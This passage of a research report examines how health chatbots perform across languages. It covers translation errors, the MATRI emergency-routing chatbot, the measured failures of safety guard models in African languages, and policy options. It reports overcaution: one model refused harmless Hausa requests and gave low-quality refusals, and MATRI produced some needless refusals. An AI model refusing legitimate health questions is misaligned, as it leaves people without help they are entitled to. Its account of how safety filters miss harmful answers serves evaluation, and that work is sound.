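| | Group A | Group B |
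|---|---|---|
| People who ask | 1,000 | 400 |
| Questions that are serious | 20% | 40% |
| Serious questions that get a harmful answer | 5% | 15% |
| Harmful answers that the reader doesn't spot | 50% | 75% |
| Unspotted errors that no clinician corrects | 50% | 80% |
| Harmful answers left uncorrected | 2.5 | 14.4 |

Group B asks less than half as many questions as group A but ends up with nearly six times as many uncorrected harmful answers. If the model answered group B as well as it answers group A, group B would still have 4.8 uncorrected harmful answers, about twice group A's number. A better model can therefore remove the language gap and still leave some people more exposed than others.

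The factors also affect each other. Someone who can't afford a doctor may wait until an illness is serious before asking anyone, including a chatbot.

### People with limited English in the United States

The US officially defines limited English proficiency as speaking English less than "very well". In 2024, 28.9 million people met this definition, including 23.5 million immigrants, according to Migration Policy Institute's *Frequently Requested Statistics on Immigrants and Immigration in the United States*. The 2025 figures in USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home* imply a total of about 27 million.

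Most US immigrants with limited English don't speak a lower-resource language. KFF, a nonprofit that studies US health policy, reports that 63% of them speak Spanish and 7% speak Chinese. Frontier models do well in both, so the language gap is probably small for most of this group if they use one. The gap is more worrying for the 23% whose languages are outside the top five.

Immigrants with limited English can have trouble reaching any clinician, whatever language the clinician speaks. KFF (2025) and The New York Times surveyed 1,805 immigrants in the autumn of 2025, including 693 with limited English. Of these 693, 23% had no health insurance, compared with 10% of immigrants who spoke English well. Among parents with limited English, 42% said a child's care had been delayed or skipped in the past year, compared with 30% of all immigrant parents.

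Language was only one of the reasons immigrants put off care. Among those who had put off their own care and answered the survey in a language other than English, 24% cited language difficulties. Of all the immigrants who had put off care, 63% cited cost or lack of insurance.

Those who do see a doctor may struggle to talk to them. JUCM's *Many Physicians Lack Reliable Resources For Language Interpretation* summarises a survey of 230 primary care physicians, in which 50.4% regularly used professional interpreters and 53.0% regularly relied on relatives, staff or other stand-ins. Nearly 71% were not confident they could involve patients with limited English in treatment decisions. Quigley, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Concordance and Interpreter Use for Spanish-Preferring Patients*, report that a lower share, under a third of outpatient providers, regularly used professional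 interpreters.

A doctor is often best placed to catch a chatbot's errors, but a language barrier can keep the doctor from hearing about them. A patient who has stopped a medicine on a chatbot's advice may have to explain this through a teenage son, or may not mention it at all.

Interpreters are especially hard to find for less common languages, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). The people most likely to get a poor answer from a chatbot may therefore also find it hardest to discuss that answer with a doctor.

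Federal policy has made access to language help less certain. An executive order designated English as the official language, but KFF's *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* explains that other laws still require health services to provide language help. In July 2025, KFF Health News reported in an article also called *Lost in translation* that budget cuts had left some providers scrambling and that some patients were afraid to ask for an interpreter.

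### What surveys show about their use of AI

In a May 2026 poll of 2,480 US adults (KFF, 2026), 29% said they asked AI about their health at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. The share was higher among Hispanic adults than among White adults. But the poll was offered only in English and Spanish, and just 73 people took it in Spanish, so it can't show how often people with limited English use chatbots. KFF's survey of immigrants reached many more people with limited English, but its report on health care has no figures on AI.

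In an earlier poll by KFF (2026), from February and March, most people who used AI for health said they wanted a quick answer. But 19% of users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, as did 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured ones to have asked AI about their mental health (30% against 14%), but the two groups were equally likely to have asked about physical health. Many immigrants with limited English are poor or uninsured, so they may have the same reasons to ask a chatbot, but this is a guess based on other groups' answers.

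Many users also don't check AI health advice with a clinician. Of the adults who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider. The other 42% were not necessarily all at risk, since some may have had trivial questions.

Whether people can spot an error is harder to measure, and the May poll did not test anyone with a false answer. It found that 44% of adults were not confident that they could tell true from false health information from AI. Monthly users were more confident than people who rarely or never used it (69% against 51%). Practice may have made them better at spotting errors, or people who trust their own judgment may use AI more.

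The best national data on how Latino adults use online health information covers social media. In *Engagement With and Use of Health Information on Social Media*, Rivera, Corpuz and Sanchez Karver (2025) analysed a 2022 government survey of 827 Latino and 2,563 non-Latino White social media users. Among Latino users, 22.8% said they used information from social media to make health decisions, against 13.7% of White users. Latino users were also more likely to watch health videos at least a few times a month (42.4% against 27.2%).

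Latino users were about twice as likely to think that little or none of the health information they saw on social media was false or misleading (28.9% against 13.6%). They may be less alert to misinformation, or they may see less of it, since the survey did not check what was in their feeds. They were about as likely as White users to discuss what they found with a health care provider, so their greater use of social media doesn't seem to have replaced those conversations.

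The study compared ethnic groups without separating Spanish speakers from English speakers, so its results don't measure people with limited English. Two thirds of Hispanic people in the United States were born there, according to the Migration Policy Institute. People who rely on Spanish-language social media were more likely to hold a false belief about the 2020 election, but that doesn't show how they would judge a chatbot's advice about a fever.

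### People in countries with few clinicians

A chatbot's mistake can do more damage where a second opinion is far away or expensive. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) studied real ChatGPT conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They paid 1,252 people, recruited through the crowdwork site Clickworker, to donate their complete histories. Of the 202,590 conversations, dated December 2022 to February 2026, 15,555 were about health.

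Google's AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each of ChatGPT's health replies from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The score reflected how likely the reply was to cause harm, how severe the harm could be and whether the reply included suitable warnings. Each conversation got the score of its worst reply, and the researchers called it high-risk if that score was 3 or lower.

They then gave the judge a profile of the user, built from what that person had revealed in earlier chats, and had it score some conversations again. This was possible for 5,657 conversations from 427 users. The last two columns of the table cover only these conversations.

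| Country | Health conversations | High-risk | High-risk without the profile | High-risk with the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 6,343 | 21.5% | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Nigeria | 2,976 | 20.6% | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Brazil | 4,657 | 22.3% | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Pakistan | 1,579 | 26.3% | 36.5% | 51.1% |

When the judge was given the user's profile, the share of replies it rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. In one case, ChatGPT recommended heavy exercises to a user in India. The judge first scored the reply 6, then lowered the score to 1 when the profile showed that the user had had surgery on the small intestine. ChatGPT may not have had access to every earlier chat, so it may have been unable to avoid some of these errors.

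The instructions for the second round also let the judge adjust the overall score by a point for more or less vulnerable users, which could explain part of the change. But the judge rated likelihood, severity and warnings separately, using the same scales in both rounds, and all three ratings moved towards higher risk.

Results were much worse for serious questions. Without the profile, the judge rated 40% to 48% of conversations about managing a condition as high-risk, and 33% to 40% of those about symptoms, compared with 8% to 12% of those about general health information. In one conversation about chest pain on exertion, ChatGPT listed only harmless causes. In another, it advised against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease.

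The headline figure of roughly one in five is the share of conversations, not replies, that were rated dangerous. Each conversation is scored by its worst reply, so longer ones have more chances to fail. If each reply independently had a 3% chance of being high-risk, a conversation with ten replies would have a 26% chance of containing at least one. Still, one dangerous reply may be enough to harm the user.

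No clinician scored the answers. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in every one. This is a weak check, because someone who expects to find a fault is more likely to see one. This check also can't show how many dangerous replies the judge missed. The study measured risk and did not follow users to see whether anyone came to harm.

The high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. Among 240 users who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about their health, it was 19.0% with GPT-5 and 27.8% with GPT-5.1. People may have brought harder questions to later models or had longer conversations with them. GPT-5.2 did better in India and Nigeria, but there were few conversations with it. The data end before OpenAI released GPT-6.

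The study does not split its safety ratings by language, so it is evidence of exposure but not of a language gap. It also has no comparison group from a richer country. In a companion paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) report that about 68% of the Indian conversations in their health and wellness group were in English. In Nigeria, 85% to 96% of conversations across all subjects were in English, depending on their purpose, so very few can have been in Hausa.

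The high-risk ratings therefore come largely from languages that models handle well, including Portuguese in Brazil. If answers in Urdu or Hausa were much worse, the national averages could easily hide the difference.

The volunteers were also better placed than many people in their countries because they were digitally literate, mostly comfortable in English and able to do paid work online. The study did not include people who use AI only through WhatsApp or a search engine. A farmer who speaks only Hausa may ask AI about health less often than a Clickworker user in Lagos, but would probably find it harder to check the answer.

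### Women who ask for someone else

Many people ask health questions on behalf of a child or an elderly parent, and in three of the four countries women did this more often than men. In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations were about a dependent, compared with 1% of men's. The figures were 9% and 4% in Pakistan and 6% and 1% in Brazil, while in India both were 3%. In Nigeria and Pakistan, this was most common among users aged 26 to 35.

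Only about 80 women in Nigeria and about 30 in Pakistan contributed any health conversations, so a few mothers who asked often could have raised these percentages considerably.

A mistake can be more serious when someone asks on another person's behalf. A mother can see that her baby is hot but can't feel whether its neck hurts, and a dose that is safe for her could be dangerous for the baby. In 15 of the 128 high-risk conversations the researcher read, the advice was unsafe because it concerned a baby or another especially vulnerable person.

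In Nigeria, women's conversations about health were also high-risk more often than men's (27.7% against 10.0%), while in the other countries the rates for women and men were almost the same. Nigerian women may have asked about sicker people, but the study doesn't separate this from other explanations. It doesn't report safety by language for questions about dependents, so we can't tell whether a mother who asks in Urdu gets worse advice than one who asks in English.

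### Users of small local models

Going by the Hausa study, people who use a small local model in a lower-resource language probably get the worst answers of anyone discussed here. People choose small models because they have no reliable connection or can't pay for a better service, and those without a connection can't check the answers online. They also may not know which model an app uses.

The donated histories can't show how many patients are in this position because they all come from ChatGPT. Download counts don't help much either, because a developer can download a model once and put it in an app with a million users or none.

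One advantage of small local models is that a question can stay on the phone. This could matter to the 51% of immigrants in KFF's 2025 survey who were concerned that health providers might share patients' information with immigration enforcement. But for those who speak a lower-resource language, the most private model may also be the least accurate.

### People who mix languages

Many multilingual people switch between languages in conversation, and some type their language in Roman letters, as in the Nepali study. Translated test questions don't reflect either habit, so they may overstate how well a model would handle these people's real messages.

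*Multilingual Conversational AI for Financial Assistance* (2025), a paper about banking chatbots in India, says many leading models still struggle with messages that mix languages. It also describes a Microsoft Research experiment in which multilingual users strongly preferred chatbots that mixed languages too. Neither point is about health, but a chatbot that replies in formal Hindi to someone who writes in a casual mix of languages could be harder to follow.

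It isn't clear how common messages that mix languages are. In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), only 1.6% to 3.2% of messages to chatbots contained more than one language. The participants were discussing university life and culture, mostly in English, Dutch and Papiamentu. People may mix languages more when they discuss illness, especially if they learned the names of their medicines in English.

Large datasets can undercount these users. The language-detection software that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used can misread Hindi and Urdu written in Roman letters, so for India, Nigeria and Pakistan they recorded only whether a conversation was in English. In India, 80.7% of conversations about emotional struggles and self-worth were in English when people wanted information or help with a task, compared with 70.8% when they were mainly expressing feelings. The software that sorted conversations by purpose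 was not very accurate, so the difference is uncertain. If it is real, tests in English will miss some of the conversations in which people are most distressed.

### People who speak instead of type

Voice systems are useful to people who can't read or write easily, including some who speak a language well but never learned to write it. In many of these systems, speech recognition software turns the question into text, and a language model answers that text. If the software mishears the question, the model can give an answer that is correct for the text but not for what the person asked.

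Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. A transcript with a low error rate can still get the medical meaning wrong. Suppose a mother says, "My son has not passed urine today," which can be a sign of dangerous dehydration. If the software drops "not", it makes only one error in seven words (14%) but reverses the meaning, whereas writing "to day" for "today" counts as two errors (29%) and leaves the meaning unchanged.

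Speech recognition mistakes are probably more common in languages with few recordings to learn from, and in accents or dialects that are rare in those recordings. Typed tests such as *HealMed* can't detect these mistakes because they skip speech recognition. An audit of the language gap for voice users would have to start with recordings of patients and check whether the software transcribed symptoms, negatives and doses correctly. Voice users who can't read the transcript may also find errors harder to spot.

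### The same people may gain the most

A chatbot's advice should be compared with what people would have done without it. For a parent with no doctor nearby, the alternative may be a neighbour's guess or a false post in a family group. In the NOHARM test of doctors' questions, doing nothing was riskier than following the advice of any model tested.

The donated histories also contain many good answers. The median score was 6 out of 7 in every country, and the most common score was 7. General explanations of health topics had the lowest rates of risk, so a chatbot that explains a diagnosis in someone's own language could help them even if it is unreliable on doses.

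This is only indirect evidence of benefit. KFF found that 92% of US adults who had used AI for physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, but people may also be satisfied when a chatbot has wrongly reassured them. Neither the polls nor the donated histories compared the health of people who used a chatbot with that of similar people who didn't. A trial of the benefit in Hausa or Spanish would need to make that comparison among people who ask in that language.

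A chatbot could raise or lower the number of children who get care, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 parents each have a child who needs urgent care. Without advice, 300 would stay at home. A good chatbot persuades 100 of these 300 to go to a clinic but wrongly reassures 20 of the other 700, who then stay at home, so 80 more children get care. A chatbot that works poorly in the parents' language persuades only 30 and wrongly reassures 70, so 40 fewer children get care. In a city where 950 of the 1,000 would have gone anyway, even a perfect chatbot could help only 50 more.

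## Which safeguards narrow the gap?

The best-tested safeguard gives prewritten advice to people with dangerous symptoms and uses a chatbot to answer everyone else from local medical guidelines. In tests of a maternal health chatbot in India, this approach detected 86% to 91% of the cases that needed care, depending on the language. Translating through English is reliable only in some languages, and filters that screen answers often fail in African languages. Human handover and monitoring can catch errors that software misses, but both need people who speak the language.

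### Translating into English and back

A chatbot can translate a Hausa question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer into Hausa. Unlike extra training on multilingual medical data, this doesn't change the model. It should help most with small models, which often get facts right in English but not in other languages. Frontier models did slightly better on exam questions in the original languages than in English, so translation could make their answers worse.

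Frontier models translate formal medical documents well, at least by automated measures. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had four models from late 2025 translate 22 English leaflets about vaccines and cancer into eight languages. Each model then translated its own work back into English, and the researchers used LaBSE software to score how similar the result was to the original. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average similarity was 0.952 for Tagalog and Haitian Creole and 0.948 for Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese. The difference was not statistically significant.

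These scores are weak evidence of safety. Professional translations scored only 0.92 to 0.94 on the same test, slightly below the models' average of 0.95, which suggests that the score partly reflects how literal the wording is. But when the team compared the models' work directly with professional translations, translations into lower-resource languages scored significantly worse. A similarity score can also stay high when one crucial word changes. Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that their measures could miss an invented dose or a "take" changed to "do not take", and no clinician checked the translations. They also tested only translation out of English, while a chatbot must first translate a patient's informal message into English.

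Human graders found much larger gaps with earlier tools. In a 2024 study of children's hospital discharge instructions, 33.3% of ChatGPT's Haitian Creole translations had potentially clinically significant errors, according to Medical Xpress (2024). The figure was 23.3% for Google Translate and 8.3% for professional translators. The American Academy of Pediatrics notes that the test used only 20 standard instructions.

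*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) used instructions that a Seattle children's hospital had given to families. Professional translators graded 148 short sections without knowing whether a person or a machine had translated them. The table shows how many sections had an error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

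| Language | Machine translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

In one machine translation, a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, became a "test tube". Another left out the instruction to take rescue medicine for worsening asthma. The results show that a service can work well in Spanish and be unusable in another language. They don't show how a frontier model would do in Somali, because the hospital used Microsoft's dedicated translation software, partly because staff feared that a language model would invent things.

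Suppose a woman asks a chatbot in Chinese whether her father should take tonight's Coumadin, a blood thinner, after a test found that his level was too high. The software translates her question correctly into English, and the model replies that he should take no more Coumadin until his doctor has reviewed the results. But when the software translates the reply back into Chinese, it turns "Coumadin" into "soybean". The father gives up soybean, keeps taking the drug and risks serious bleeding. A doctor or an AI judge who checked only the English text would approve the answer, because the error appears only in the Chinese.

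The soybean error is a real example from tests of Google Translate in 2019 and early 2020, reported in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021). Current models are much less likely to make this mistake, but a check of the English text alone would still miss a similar one.

Translating the Chinese answer back into English would reveal the soybean, but not a mistake in the translated question. If "my child can't drink" becomes "my child doesn't want to drink", the model never receives the danger sign, and its answer can be wrong even if it is translated perfectly. The chatbot could reduce this risk by repeating the symptoms in the parent's language and asking whether they are right.

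Translation can also change the advice even when the symptoms described stay the same, because the original language is a clue to where the patient lives. In Wong's headache experiment, Gemini was more likely to recommend the emergency room after translating the Japanese message into English.

A human editor can catch many of these errors. In *Evaluating human in the loop strategies* (2025), Brewster, Tse and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4o's translations of discharge instructions with the same translations corrected by linguists and with fully professional ones, in six languages including Somali and Bengali. They report that the edited translations took 7.1 minutes on average and the professional ones 16.8. At that speed, one linguist could edit about eight translations an hour, which is practical for a hospital's leaflets but not for a chatbot with thousands of users.

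### Local guidelines and a separate route for emergencies

Retrieval can give a model local medical knowledge that it lacks or fails to use. In the neuroradiology tests, models followed guidelines from outside the United States far more often when researchers attached the full text. But a model can still miss an emergency even when given the right guideline, so some services handle dangerous questions separately.

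Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *MATRI*, describe a WhatsApp chatbot that does both. MATRI answers questions about pregnancy, birth and newborns in English, Hindi and Assamese, a language of north-east India. It works in four steps:

1. Software works out whether the message concerns a pregnancy, a woman who has recently given birth or a newborn, since the same symptom can be more urgent in one case than another.
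2. Fixed rules look for explicit danger signs such as "heavy bleeding". If they find none, the software compares an English translation of the message with 22 descriptions of emergencies. Messages that match get a reply written by experts, which tells the user to seek care immediately or the same day.
3. For other messages, MATRI retrieves seven passages from vetted Indian guidelines, and a language model answers from them.
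4. The system checks again for an emergency after the model has drafted its answer, and can replace the draft with the experts' reply.

Experts wrote 150 patient profiles to test the emergency checks, and the team turned each one into a question in all three languages. Ninety of the patients needed care, half of them immediately.

| Language | Sent for care, of 90 who needed it | Immediate emergencies missed, of 45 | Immediate emergencies told to seek care the same day |
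|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82 (91.1%) | 0 | 5 |
| Hindi | 80 (88.9%) | 1 | 6 |
| Assamese | 77 (85.6%) | 3 | 3 |

The difference of five patients between English and Assamese could easily be chance. MATRI recognised 97% of immediate emergencies and 80% of less urgent cases, which made up most of the misses. It also sent 24 of the 180 patients who needed no urgent care to a clinic. The second check was essential, because 160 of the 263 decisions to send someone for care came only after the model had drafted an answer.

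The team also tried MATRI on 781 real questions from users, and 17 triggered a prewritten reply. Three maternal health experts agreed with 15 of these decisions, including all four emergencies, and judged the other two needless refusals. They did not review all of the other 764 questions, so the test can't show how many emergencies MATRI missed.

An AI judge scored answers to the 781 questions from 1 (best) to 3. The average for correctness was 1.52 with neither safeguard, 1.57 with retrieval alone, 1.46 with the emergency checks alone and 1.39 with both. Retrieval alone didn't improve average correctness, perhaps because the search can miss what the model needs. In a separate test, the top ten passages contained no part of the answer for 12 of 100 artificial questions.

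It is less clear why adding the emergency checks to retrieval helped so much. Even if all 17 prewritten replies had turned the worst possible answer into the best, the average would have improved by only about 0.04, but it improved by 0.18. Something else probably differed between the versions.

MATRI searches for guidelines using the patient's original words. When the team translated questions into English before searching, the judge rated the answers slightly less correct (1.65 against 1.60) and slightly worse at flagging emergencies (1.28 against 1.24), but the answers fit the retrieved passages better.

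The emergency route also created a language gap, because its prewritten replies were at first only in English. A Hindi speaker with a dangerous symptom could get an urgent warning she couldn't read. Jha and colleagues conclude that a service needs these replies in each user's language.

To check the AI judge, the researchers compared its ratings with those of the three experts on 59 answers. An early version had marked answers down for saying "I don't know" and treated Indian guidelines as mistakes. Showing the judge the retrieved passages helped, but its agreement with the experts on correctness was still modest (kappa 0.31). The experts agreed with one another only somewhat more (0.45). On communication quality, kappa was 0.14 among the experts and 0.05 between them and the judge, barely above chance.

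MATRI went live in January 2026, and from late February the service randomly assigned new users to MATRI or to its existing question-answering system. About 15,000 people in each group had a full 14 days of follow-up. Similar shares of the two groups sent at least one real question or comment (21.4% with MATRI and 20.2% without), but the MATRI group sent 57% more messages per person and 58% more messages about specific symptoms.

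This is good evidence that people use such a chatbot more, but not that it makes them healthier. Some may have written again because the first answer was unclear. The pilot's results aren't split by language, so they don't show whether Assamese speakers gained as much as English speakers. The live service used Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the earlier tests used GPT-4 Turbo, so the earlier error rates may not apply to it.

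### Filters that screen answers

A guard model is a separate model that reads a user's question or a chatbot's answer and labels it safe or unsafe. The service can then block an unsafe answer before the user sees it. Two recent guard models are reported to work in many languages.

Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained *PolyGuard*, a safety filter, on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, none of them African. About three quarters of the examples were machine translations, and people checked a sample of 50 items in each language. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's AI team, says its filter, Qwen3Guard, supports 119 languages and dialects. But 13 languages make up about 94% of its training data, and Qwen's published tests of how well it screens answers cover only 17 languages.

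A developer can claim to support so many languages because a guard model starts from a general language model that has already seen text in them. The guard model may apply what it learned about unsafe English or Chinese answers to a language with no safety examples, but this needs to be tested.

Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, ran such a test in ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. They started with questions written by local experts, such as health workers and lawyers, and used language models to write safety rules and conversations that followed or broke them. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of violations a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

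| Filter | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |

PolyGuard scored higher in African languages than Qwen3Guard, even though PolyGuard has no claimed support for them and Qwen3Guard has claimed support for 119 languages. Neither did well, even in English, because both use their own fixed definitions of harm and the test used other rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard uses the operator's rules instead, which probably explains its much higher scores. It did better with English rules than with translated ones, so an operator may be wise to leave the rules in English.

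The differences between languages are less certain than they appear in the table. The researchers used Google Translate for both the rules and the conversations, and one volunteer in each of four languages checked 20 examples. Some errors may therefore come from bad translations. Even so, the large drop for Qwen3Guard is a good reason to test a filter in each language before relying on it.

A filter that is accurate in the user's language can still miss bad medical advice if it looks for other kinds of harm. Qwen3Guard's categories include violence, sexual content and self-harm, but none is for wrong medical advice, so a polite answer that recommends chloroquine for the deadliest kind of malaria might pass as safe. An operator could give gpt-oss-safeguard a rule against this, but each serious mistake would need its own rule. Filters are also poorly suited to omissions, the most common serious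 error in the NOHARM tests. A filter can block an answer that lacks a warning, but the parent then gets no advice unless another answer replaces it.

### Handing the question to a person

A chatbot can pass a question to a person when it can't find an answer, when it detects danger or every time it answers. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in India that answers from material chosen by doctors. When it can't find an answer there, it sends the question to several nurse-midwives, who can reply by text or voice message, and combines their answers. Doctors then approve additions to the material, so the chatbot may be able to answer the next time.

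This approach depends on the chatbot recognising when it doesn't know the answer. *CLINIC* found that some models do this much less often in lower-resource languages. A chatbot built on such a model would hand over too few questions in the languages where its users most need help.

Having an expert check every answer avoids that problem but needs far more staff. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment of an LLM-Powered Expert-in-the-Loop Healthcare Chatbot* (2024) describes CataractBot, which answers questions about eye surgery at a hospital in Bangalore and has experts check its answers. It works in English, Hindi, Kannada, Tamil and Telugu, and patients had to be fluent in one of these to take part. That limit is sensible for a hospital, but people who speak none of these languages get no help from the chatbot or its experts.

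False alarms also use up experts' time. In MATRI's tests, 13.3% of the patients who needed no urgent care triggered an alarm. At that rate, a service that receives 1,000 routine questions a day would send 133 of them to a nurse unnecessarily. The service might have only one nurse who speaks a rare language, and that nurse can't be available at all hours.

A handover can therefore do harm if nobody replies, because a parent who reads "a nurse will answer soon" may wait at home with a child who needs a clinic. Asking several nurse-midwives, as ASHABot does, makes a reply more likely. In an emergency, it is safer to tell the parent at once, in their own language, where to go, without relying on a nurse to reply later. MATRI's emergency replies work without anyone on duty, though they can't arrange transport or check that the parent has understood.

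Developers can test for some of these failures before real patients encounter them. *SIM-UT* (2026) uses simulated patients to question three WhatsApp health chatbots already in use, including one for women with diabetes in Kenya, partly to test whether the chatbots recognise when a clinician should take over. Simulated patients can't show whether a nurse who speaks the patient's language will answer the message at night.

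### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can find problems that testers did not anticipate, but only if reviewers see enough answers in each language. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's health questions are in Hausa. A random sample of 500 answers would contain about five in Hausa, so the operator should draw a separate sample for each language. Even if reviewers found no harmful answers in a sample of 100, the true rate could still be about 3%.

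The ideal reviewer is a clinician who speaks the language natively, but such people are scarce. Martos and colleagues had professional translators grade everything. When the translators were unsure whether an error mattered medically, they passed it to paediatricians. Other services could divide the work the same way.

Ordinary speakers may also be able to do some of the checking. Taira and colleagues asked bilingual volunteers with no medical work experience to explain Google Translate's output. The volunteers found errors of meaning in 6% of the Spanish instructions and 18% of the Chinese ones, close to the 8% and 19% that professional translators had found in an earlier study. Volunteers can spot a mistranslation, such as a blood thinner translated as "soybean", but not a fluent answer that recommends the wrong drug. Automated tests cannot replace either kind of reviewer, partly because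 machine-translated questions can distort the scores, as *HealMed* found.

MATRI's team reviews its live conversations every week for missed emergencies, needless alarms and failed searches, and uses what it finds to update the system. Clinicians have not confirmed the reviewers' risk labels, and the published results don't compare error rates by language. That comparison would show whether the small difference between English and Assamese in the tests is growing in real use.

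Complaints can reveal faults between reviews if people can make them in their own language and by voice. Users report only the faults they notice, though, so they may complain about a garbled answer in Zulu but probably not about dangerous advice in fluent Zulu. Few complaints in Hausa could mean that the answers are good, that few people use the service in Hausa or that the complaint form is in English.

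### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating through English | The model knows the answer only in English | Good automated scores for frontier models; serious errors in Somali with other software | Mistakes that a check of the English text can't reveal |
| Retrieval from local guidelines | Missing or foreign medical knowledge | No gain in accuracy alone in MATRI; best scores when combined with emergency checks | The search misses the right passage, or no good guideline exists |
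| Prewritten replies to emergencies | Missed danger signs | 97% of immediate emergencies and 80% of less urgent cases recognised in three languages | Vague symptoms, false alarms and replies in the wrong language |
| Guard models | Answers that break safety rules | Scores fell sharply in African languages for two of the three filters shown | Wrong medical advice and missing warnings |
| Human handover | Questions the chatbot can't answer safely | Working services in India, but little evidence on safety by language | The chatbot doesn't ask for help, or nobody replies |
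| Monitoring by language | Faults that appear only in real use | Weekly reviews in MATRI; no measured effect on the language gap | Too few reviewers, and fluent errors that users don't report |

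## What safeguards are justified when quality differs by language?

Withholding a health chatbot in one language is justified only if its answers would do more harm than whatever people would use instead. It is often better to let the chatbot answer simpler questions and pass the riskiest ones to someone who speaks the language, as long as that person replies in time. US law requires hospitals to have a qualified translator check machine translations of important medical text, but this rule does not cover most chatbots people use at home. None of the main US, EU or WHO rules expressly requires developers to test health answers in each language.

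### Five options

Suppose a company knows that its chatbot gives good health advice in English and much worse advice in Hausa. The table lists the company's options from mildest to strictest.

| Option | What a Hausa-speaking parent gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish scores by language | The same answers as before | Few patients will look up the scores |
| Warn the user | A notice that answers in Hausa are less reliable | The parent may have nobody else to ask |
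| Restrict high-risk topics | General information, but no advice on doses, for example | Software has to recognise a risky question in Hausa |
| Require human handover | A health worker's reply to risky questions | Hausa-speaking staff may be scarce |
| Withhold the service | No health answers in Hausa | Other sources may be worse |

Published scores are mainly useful to clinics, charities and app developers who are choosing a model, and only if they measure the right thing. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that a model refused all 500 harmful requests it was given in Hausa. An AI judge rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality, and the model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless requests. It often hadn't engaged with the Hausa text at all. If a company published only refusal rates, its best score could go to a model that barely works in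 the language.

For medical questions, Gabriel and colleagues recommend scoring whether the answer is right. They also propose a "Dangerous Confidence Rate", the share of answers that are wrong, sound confident and contain no note of caution. This rate is useful because it covers the errors readers are most likely to act on.

Restricting topics can cause harm in an emergency. If a parent writes that a feverish child can't drink, "I can't discuss medicines in Hausa" is a dangerous reply. A company that restricts topics would still need a prewritten emergency reply in Hausa.

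Withholding health advice in some languages is also hard to enforce. People can use a translation tool, switch to another chatbot or mix languages in ways the software doesn't recognise. The model's developer can't recall an open model from laptops that already have it. For small local models, where the language gap is widest, the clinic or app developer that installs the model therefore often has to decide whether to withhold advice.

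### Do warnings change what people do?

Warnings can make people more careful, but the wording matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They relied less on its wrong answers but still followed some of them. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

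Warnings also work on social media posts. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, found that labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% on average and willingness to share them by 24.7%. But fact-checkers attach these labels to claims they already know are false. A chatbot company doesn't know which of its Hausa answers are wrong, so it would have to put the same warning on all of them.

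A general warning makes people doubt good answers as well as bad ones. Suppose 25 of 100 answers are harmful, and a warning leads people to ignore 40 answers without being able to tell which are harmful. On average, they will ignore 10 harmful answers and 30 good ones. Neither experiment tested a warning that a chatbot is worse in a particular language, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

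A warning is more useful if it tells people what to do. "This answer may be wrong" gives a worried parent little help, but a short list of danger signs, with advice to go to a clinic if any appear, would be useful even if the rest of the answer is poor.

### The case for restriction

One argument for stricter measures is that users can't protect themselves from errors they don't notice. Gabriel and colleagues point out that the people most likely to ask a medical question are those who know too little medicine to recognize a mistake in a fluent answer.

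The company can also run a paired audit and learn that its Hausa answers are much worse than its English ones. A parent in Kano sees only one answer in one language, so they can't make that comparison. If they knew that a quarter of such answers were harmful, they might ask someone else, but they can't make that informed choice unless the company discloses what it found.

This is a good argument for disclosure, but it supports restriction only if disclosure isn't enough. A duty to disclose also has to include a duty to test. A company that has never tested its chatbot in Hausa can truthfully say that it knows of no defect, so a duty to disclose only known faults would reward companies for not testing.

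A third argument is that poorer communities should not have to accept a lower standard. A British hospital would presumably never release an English chatbot that gave harmful answers to a quarter of questions. Releasing an equally harmful one in Hausa because Hausa speakers have fewer doctors seems to treat their safety as less important.

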